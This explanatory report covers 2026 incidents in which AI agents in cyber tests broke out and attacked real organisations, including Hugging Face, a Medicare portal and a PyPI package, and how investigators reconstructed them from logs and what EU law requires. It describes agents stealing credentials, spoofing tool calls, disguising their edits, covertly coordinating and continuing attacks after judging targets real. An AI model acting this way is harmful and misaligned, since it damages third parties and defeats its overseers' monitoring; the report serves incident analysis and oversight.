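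The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked for a second review, which suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

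GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have caught it. A model from another developer might have been safer for at least some of the searches, although it could have been fooled just as easily.

Wijk and colleagues write that they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without the model, although a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes further than the evidence when it treats the episode as a failed test of the idea that people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI. The model was most useful where somebody could check its answer. A person can check a claim that a certain agent wrote a certain message by looking up the line in the transcript, whereas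 a summary of an agent's motives depends much more on the model's judgement.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data came from the last week of that period. The terms excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

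The investigators couldn't query HPIM, the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off its own researchers' access too. They therefore couldn't rerun a step under changed conditions to test an agent's stated reasons. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and could only ask for it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so readers often get a paraphrase instead. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They accepted no payment, but they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that their wish not to discourage future cooperation influenced some decisions about the text.

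According to Fortune (2026), the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and investigators have only days to read the files. Some of the evidence had disappeared before the attack. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package store for security reasons, which erased an earlier message board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

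OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but reopened access twice. It let the investigators use its model faster during both return visits and supplied a much more complete set of transcripts for the third visit. Without the third visit, the report would have had neither the spoofed tool calls nor a convincing measure of completeness. The added access answers much of the complaint about time but not the one about independence, since OpenAI decided whether the investigators could return and which events they could study.

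OpenAI also supplied every transcript and board entry. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they couldn't retrieve a second copy to compare. They did have an outside account of one event. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

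## How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records of the July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face had to investigate the attack without the agents' transcripts. It had its own logs and others it recovered from a machine the agents had used, but at first it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI had the transcripts but didn't know its agents had attacked anyone. The companies didn't connect their records until 20 July 2026, a week after the intrusion ended.

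The agents left OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, the package store they also used as a message board. OpenAI's incident report, published in August, gives dates for the main steps up to the download of source code. The last row of the table comes from Hugging Face.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. It becomes their launchpad. |
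| 11 July, 04:38 | One of Hugging Face's workers, the programs that process users' datasets, discloses internal settings |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a worker |
| 11–12 July, around midnight | An agent gains rights equivalent to an administrator's in a Kubernetes cluster |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |

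### Rebuilding the attack from the launchpad's logs

Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the report's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. It sorted them into about 6,280 clusters (groups of actions, not Kubernetes clusters), with an average of fewer than three actions each.

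The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the activity was:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into the clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
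| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

They add up to 17,613, the exact total on Hugging Face's replay page.

The actions came from the agents' own logs on the launchpad, some of which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the intrusion. Its investigators linked the entries to shell commands and to submissions, the pieces of code that agents had sent to the program on the launchpad. They then looked for the same actions in Hugging Face's platform logs, mainly those of its dataset-processing nodes, its public interface and the affected pod. For example, if a launchpad entry shows a request for part of a dataset, the interface's log should contain that request, and the pod's log may show what it triggered.

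The agents had administrator rights on the launchpad, so they could have altered its logs. Hugging Face's systems wrote the platform logs, but the launchpad had no direct network path to the cluster, and those logs can't show what happened on the launchpad. An action that appears in both sets of logs is well supported, but the evidence for an action that never left the launchpad comes from a record that the attackers controlled.

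The reconstruction is also incomplete. Hugging Face recovered only some of the launchpad's logs and could decipher most but not all of the material that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. The figure of 17,600 is therefore a minimum, and nobody can tell from these logs how much is missing. Someone could estimate this by drawing a random sample of attack commands from OpenAI's transcripts and checking how many appear in Hugging Face's reconstruction, but OpenAI's report contains no such comparison.

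Complete records matter most for Hugging Face's claims about what did not happen. It reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test the agents were trying to pass. A lost launchpad log doesn't by itself undermine this claim, because Hugging Face's servers should have their own record of every dataset they served. The claim does depend on those server logs being complete.

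Hugging Face's timeline also begins earlier than OpenAI's. Its first recovered action dates from 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed code on the launchpad. The earliest entries may be ordinary submissions from agents that were still exploring the program. This would fit OpenAI's finding that agents shared instructions on the message board for exploiting it at 03:32.

A third record came from outside both companies. The agents stored tools and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories, and a security company found two of the repositories during routine monitoring. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, according to its sponsored article in SC Media. The security company's platform recorded the upload times, so they don't depend on OpenAI's or Hugging Face's clocks. The uploads span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign.

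The company has a commercial interest in the story, but other researchers can check the files because Hugging Face's malware scanning sent copies to VirusTotal, which gives subscribers access to them. The files include a change to a container image, and the company couldn't determine the purpose of that change. The transcript of the agent that made it might explain it.

### Language models as log readers

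Hugging Face used language models from the start. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a model helps sort the company's security signals and that a correlation among them revealed the intrusion. The agents had spread through its clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face then improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it reacted more slowly that weekend.

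Hugging Face also ran analysis agents over the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours, while people would usually have needed days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models through their providers' interfaces. Investigating an intrusion requires submitting the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish the investigation from an attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines.

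This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers it tried first. If OpenAI was among them, a hosted analysis would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents were responsible, though nobody could have known that at the time. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a local model before an incident.

The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis. As in the OpenAI investigation, a person could easily check a claim about a single command, but it was harder to check a judgment that an action was a decoy. Here, the model also had to make that judgment without seeing the agents' reasoning.

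### One credential, many actors

Even a complete log would have left Hugging Face unsure who did what. OpenAI had the same problem with its own package store, Artifactory, because many of its research workloads shared a credential by design. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of models' network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address.

The agents made this worse by gaining administrator rights and creating their own accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An investigator can connect such an account to a run only by finding the transcript in which an agent created or used it, and several agents may have shared its password. OpenAI had stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but on 9 July agents obtained access tokens from Artifactory anonymously, so the problem remained.

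Hugging Face had a comparable problem with a connector, part of a tool for managing access to its Kubernetes clusters. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent read the connector's secret, then used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. According to noze, the secret was a single shared credential bound to "system:masters", the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. If so, each cluster's audit log would attribute both the agent's requests and legitimate requests made through the tool to the connector. Investigators would have needed further evidence, such as the tool's own log, to tell them apart.

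The published accounts differ on how far the agents got with this access. OpenAI's report describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another, but elsewhere it refers to administrative and host-level access "across multiple" clusters. The security company's article describes administrator rights in several clusters. A credential that can open about 54 destinations doesn't show which of them an agent changed, so Hugging Face would have had to check the logs of each.

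The agents also used identities that belonged to people and machines. They found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset, and later used the service account of a hijacked worker and temporary credentials issued to a node. Hugging Face's logs would therefore have recorded much of the attack under the names of its own users and machines. The summary of the company's report refers throughout to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part.

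OpenAI can use its transcripts to attribute actions more precisely. For example, it could establish that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, not the internal research model, had used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Hugging Face could see at most that someone with a valid credential had read them.

### The alerts before 20 July

OpenAI's people came across parts of the problem several times before they connected them:

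| Date | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for reachable services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. | The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
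| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights | They shut it down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's disclosure of the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls from roles belonging to Artifactory | Responders investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |

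The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

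Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the intrusion. Agents in other runs had been leaving messages in Artifactory since May, and the internal research model had trained during that time. But OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Preserving the storage on 5 July helped the later inquiry. The rebuilt Artifactory no longer contained the old message board, but OpenAI still had the old instance's data, which is probably how its report can date the board's first message to 17:06 UTC on 12 May. Wiping and reinstalling the server would also have restored the service, but it would have destroyed that evidence.

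By 17 July, OpenAI's message board contained Hugging Face's stolen credentials and Hugging Face had logs of their use, but neither company had the other's evidence. OpenAI asked about its own data, and nobody seems to have compared the records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but it shows that timelines of the response need checking too.

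Records of an earlier contact between the agents and Hugging Face were almost eight weeks old by then. On 26 May, agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI's web cache logged the requests they made, and Hugging Face's servers presumably did too. OpenAI has found no evidence that these requests were part of the July intrusion, but the requests showed that its agents would use other people's accounts.

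The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Meanwhile, agents read 956 OpenAI secrets, took over one of the company's host machines, and deleted pods and storage volumes that the agents had created. The secrets included credentials for sensors used by the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an investigator should check anything it recorded after 14:43, when the agents got the secrets, against a second source.

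### Two credentials, a hostname and a storage account

OpenAI finally made the connection to Hugging Face through a third party. The agents had used a customer's leaked password or key to store files in an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI's responders preserved the account's contents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. When they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident.

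Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

The replaced credentials were fairly weak evidence on their own. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that it was replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, so a replaced credential hadn't necessarily been stolen. Anyone who found the leaked user credentials could also have used them. OpenAI therefore says this match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

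The storage account was stronger evidence, because two unrelated attackers were unlikely to choose the same stranger's account during the same few days, though both could have found the same leaked login. The hostname belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment, which linked the intrusion directly to OpenAI. An attacker might have planted the hostname to mislead investigators, but that would hardly explain why OpenAI's own responders had found the same account and credentials. Together, the three matches make a coincidence very unlikely.

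They linked the companies but couldn't identify the agents responsible. For that, OpenAI needed its transcripts and message board.

Hugging Face might have shortened the search by sharing the hostname or the storage account earlier. Its public disclosure contained neither, but publishing the account's name would have exposed an uninvolved customer and perhaps warned an attacker who was still active. Sharing the details privately on 17 July would have avoided both problems. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so Hugging Face may not have known it by then.

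Most of this sequence comes from OpenAI's account. The review by Redwood Research and METR did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Hugging Face's reconstruction isn't a fully independent check on OpenAI because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026).

### OpenAI's plan for monitoring and response

OpenAI's report sets out changes to its monitoring and incident response. Some were in place by August, while others were still in development:

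| Area | In place by August 2026 | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure logs | Monitoring tools that had raised the June and July alerts | A common minimum of monitoring for identities, networks and administrative actions, with more sensors on host machines |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Extended to training and evaluation of frontier models, and to agents that write code inside OpenAI | Coverage of every workload in which a model has tools |
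| Stopping a run | Responders who receive the most serious alerts can end an experiment at any hour | Software that finds and halts all runs of one type, and automatic termination if nobody responds |
| Escalation | A general plan for AI safety incidents | Fixed severity levels, named teams and clear authority to pause work |

The most important change is probably that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show that an alert about it is false within 30 minutes of being notified. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors surface something concerning. On 27 June, responders had a genuine alert and let the run continue. They would have had to pause it under the new rule, if the rule applied, but the alert came from a network monitoring tool, and OpenAI was still working out how to handle such security signals.

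OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and hasn't published the test.

OpenAI also writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But the outside investigators found spoofed tool calls in the transcripts, so the statement can be true only if the graders and monitors read a log other than the transcripts or if OpenAI missed those cases.

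The plan leaves some gaps in the evidence. It doesn't commit OpenAI to recording a time for every transcript entry, although the outside investigators had to estimate those times, and it doesn't mention tamper-evident storage. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to giving every run its own credential. A new monitor could raise the alarm sooner, but if several runs still shared a credential, responders would have to stop all of them or first work out which one had triggered it.

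## Four other agent incidents of 2026 and how long discovery took

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion in its own security signals. In three other incidents of 2026, the organisation running the agents worked out what had happened and then told the people affected. Much less is known about the fourth incident, in which a Google Gemini model broke into three companies. The cases differ in which record revealed the agent's actions, who held that record and how long it took anyone to look at it.

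### AISI: an alert from the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found its incident within three days. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet between 25 and 28 July. AISI counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

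AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so outgoing traffic alone was not suspicious. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public GitHub project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

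AISI knew from the alert which system to look at. It then had to go through the full set of runs, using automated transcript scanning and expert reading, to learn what the agents had done and whether the same thing had happened in other runs. This took hours and days.

AISI was also somewhat lucky to discover the behaviour when it did. The alert came from general monitoring of its systems, not from software built to watch the test, and the agents' earlier actions apparently hadn't triggered an alert. An agent that never used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI concedes that monitoring the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing such monitoring.

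GitHub held another record, but the agent could change parts of it. When somebody publicly questioned the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A project maintainer rejected the code, so at least one outsider knew someone had tried to insert it. Nothing in AISI's report suggests the maintainer could tell who was behind the attempt. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agents had left on the platform. The removal protects other users, but an outside investigator would now depend on whatever copies the two organisations kept.

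AISI published its account on 4 August, the same day a second testing organisation reported its own cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had told GitHub beforehand but doesn't give the date. It also can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and it is still checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

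### Anthropic: transcripts that nobody had searched

Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI disclosed its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's model Claude could have obtained internet access. The reviewers looked for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been isolated from it. They found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second.

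In six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It ran on 15 real systems, and the model obtained a security company's credentials from one of them.
- In one run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

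The earliest incidents date from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months. The delay had little to do with missing logs, since Anthropic found what it needed within two days of looking. It acknowledges that it and Irregular, which provided the test environments, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Both had believed the tests were offline, so they probably saw little reason to look for outside connections.

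The search was also fairly easy to define, because contact with the internet leaves concrete traces in a transcript, such as a reply from a real server. Deception, such as the spoofed tool calls at OpenAI, is harder to search for.

The transcripts recorded the models' reasoning, which the victims' own logs could not. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real, and it continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Without this reasoning, an investigator could hardly have told the two cases apart.

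Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July, when it published its findings, it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published the package, had automatically removed it after about an hour. PyPI's systems evidently detected the threat, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own transcripts.

In its statement, Anthropic didn't give the day of any break-in, estimate how many incidents its search may have missed, or explain how it decided which runs could have had internet access. The last omission matters because Anthropic had already been wrong about which tests were offline. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

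### Services Australia: an email to a public inbox

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

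Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. All times are Australian:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
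| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, which could be the same day in California. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

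OpenAI said in its email that, according to its own records, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

Much less is public about the agency's logs. On 18 September, its security team was still reviewing them to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. That afternoon, a briefing for the minister stated there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The wording closely follows OpenAI's email, so the assurance may have rested mainly on OpenAI's review. To check the assurance independently, the agency would have to search its logs for everything the agent did through its connections, including anything the email left out.

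OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If the portal's logs recorded the agent's requests, nobody had acted on those records in 83 days.

Kwon said OpenAI delayed notifying Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even when it has only partial information. An alarm also goes off if a model in training uses the internet in an unintended way, which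 allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

The amount of data may explain at least part of the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it. Information Age reports that OpenAI is reviewing around 50 petabytes, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The amount of data doesn't explain the next 29 days, when OpenAI already knew which portal its agent had entered.

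The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the incident and on 10 November accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It did not release the findings, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Outsiders therefore still can't compare OpenAI's record of the breach with the portal's.

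### Google: a test in May, a confirmation in September

In May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, which also provided the environments for Anthropic's tests. Public confirmation came in September. It is unclear which record revealed the break-ins, who found it, and when the three companies learned of them.

Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July, and Irregular began an investigation. Checking tests for other customers would have been an obvious next step, but it is unknown whether the Gemini case came to light this way. Without a discovery date, nobody can tell how much of the delay came from failing to notice the break-ins and how much came from not disclosing them.

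### The delays side by side

The numbers in brackets count days from the first known unsanctioned action. Ranges appear where only the month is known.

| Case | First action | Operator found it | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July (3) | Before publication, day unknown (at most 10) | 4 August (10) |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | April, day unknown | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117), one organisation not reached by 30 July | 30 July (91–120) |
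| Services Australia, Australian dates | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54) | 10 September (83) | 24 September (97) |
| Google | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown (93–152) |

After delays this long, the victim's own evidence can already be gone. AWS keeps its automatic Event history for 90 days. A company with no other cloud log that heard from Anthropic on 27 July could look back only to 28 April, so the record of a break-in earlier in April would have expired. A company that heard after 83 days, as Services Australia did, would have had one week left to save the relevant entries.

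The table also includes only incidents that have been discovered, so it would leave out a break-in from last winter that nobody has noticed yet. As OpenAI reviews runs from as far back as November 2025, it may add cases with much longer delays, even if its current monitoring catches new ones within hours.

### Why the incidents are hard to count

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covers 44 incidents, including some in which agents tried to hide their tracks. At least three of the four cases here can't be among the 44, because the AISI and Services Australia incidents had not happened yet and Anthropic didn't discover its own incident until July. Another reason to treat 44 as a minimum is that an agent that hid its tracks successfully would not appear in the count.

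Organisations also count incidents differently. Anthropic groups six runs into three incidents, one for each organisation affected. AISI lists 19 actions but says they weren't separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. If AISI counted by organisation affected, as Anthropic does, it might report only a handful.

The rates are also hard to compare. About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic found a break-in in one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed, although Mythos 5 was involved in both cases. AISI's figure comes from a single hard test with open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that the task couldn't be solved by permitted means. Anthropic searched far more runs and counted only successful break-ins, whereas most of AISI's 19 actions were attempts.

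A larger problem is that the companies mostly decide which incidents become public. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, Fortune reports. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

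Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without a company's help. Fortune (2026) describes how independent researchers traced further activity by OpenAI's agents through records that websites happened to publish. A chemistry wiki's history contained close to 30 edits in which agents left each other links. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single address. Most organisations keep their server logs private, so these researchers could not have seen the same traffic on those sites.

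A company with no reported incidents may have contained its agents well, or it may not have searched. KBC reports that Anthropic told the Australian committee it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government site. That is better evidence than an absence of reported incidents, but only Anthropic holds the full set of transcripts and knows what its search could detect. Before 23 July, Anthropic could truthfully have said it knew of no break-ins by its models, although its transcripts had contained evidence of them since April.

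## Legal duties to keep logs, and who may inspect them

In the incidents of 2026, companies mostly chose which records to keep and whom to show them to. The law partly limits that choice. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and others because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

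The online shop's repair agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require any record of the database's deletion. If the shop used an agent to reject job applicants, the duty to keep logs would probably apply.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
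| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give a competent authority access to the logs under its control, if the authority makes a reasoned request |
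| 26(12) | Deployer | Cooperate when an authority takes action concerning the system |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 19.

The European Commission's *Article 12* defines the events to log by the purpose of logging them. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention tool calls, arguments or a model's reasoning. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced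 a match and who verified the result.

A company could argue that tool names and times, which OpenTelemetry records by default, are enough for any other system. A regulator could reply that the risk often depends on the arguments passed to the tools. A log that shows an agent rejected a candidate, but not which candidate or why, does little to identify a risky situation. The regulator's reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but the wording allows both.

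*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a still broader duty. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection but not whether the recruiter had seen the application. This is a good reason to record more, but Article 12 requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems.

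The retention duties cover only logs under a company's control. If a supplier hosts the log, the deployer may lose access when the contract ends. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, calls "our vendor logs it for us" a fragile answer because the system may stay in use longer than the contract. Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

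Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months. An authority investigating a harm from three years ago may therefore find a full description of the system's design and no record of what it did. If the six-month duty had applied to the agents in the 2026 incidents, it would have covered the 83 days before Services Australia learned of its breach, but not the oldest runs in OpenAI's review, which goes back to November 2025.

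Only authorities can demand the logs under Articles 12, 19 and 26. The EU's amending law says that bodies protecting fundamental rights should send their information requests to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Those bodies keep any power they already have to ask companies directly. The EU's AI Office can request information and inspect premises for the systems it supervises, including those built into the largest online platforms. A rejected applicant can ask for their own personal data under data protection law, but neither they nor an independent researcher can use these articles to demand the system's log.

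### Does the Act require tamper-evident logs?

People often claim that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires tamper-evident logs, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus comes close to claiming this too. Its chapter on auditability (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) quotes Article 12 along with documents from China and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The chapter concludes that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are "automatic, tamper-evident, and comprehensive enough" to reconstruct an AI system's decisions.

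Article 12 uses the word "automatic", but Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention hashes, signatures, write-once storage or later edits. The other passages the chapter quotes call for traceability, operational logs and a "complete" audit mechanism, but do not mention tamper-evidence. Tamper-evidence appears instead in the chapter's examples from companies such as IBM and Alibaba Cloud.

A lawyer could still try to derive a duty to keep tamper-evident logs from other wording in the Act. Article 12 asks for an appropriate level of traceability, which a log that anyone can rewrite hardly provides. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but its rule on attacks concerns unauthorised outsiders who alter a system's use, outputs or performance, not an operator that edits its own log. Tamper-evident storage may help a company convince a regulator that its logs are reliable, but a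 supplier shouldn't say the Act expressly requires it.

The Consensus recommends much more than the Act requires. Under its recommendations, the agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The developer should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer should configure the logging for its own setting, protect the logs and make tampering detectable. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software coordinating them should keep their records consistent. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so nobody has to follow it.

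### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The logging duties do not apply yet. The amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The main reasons it gives are delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

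A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Agents change often, so providers and regulators may well disagree about whether a new underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

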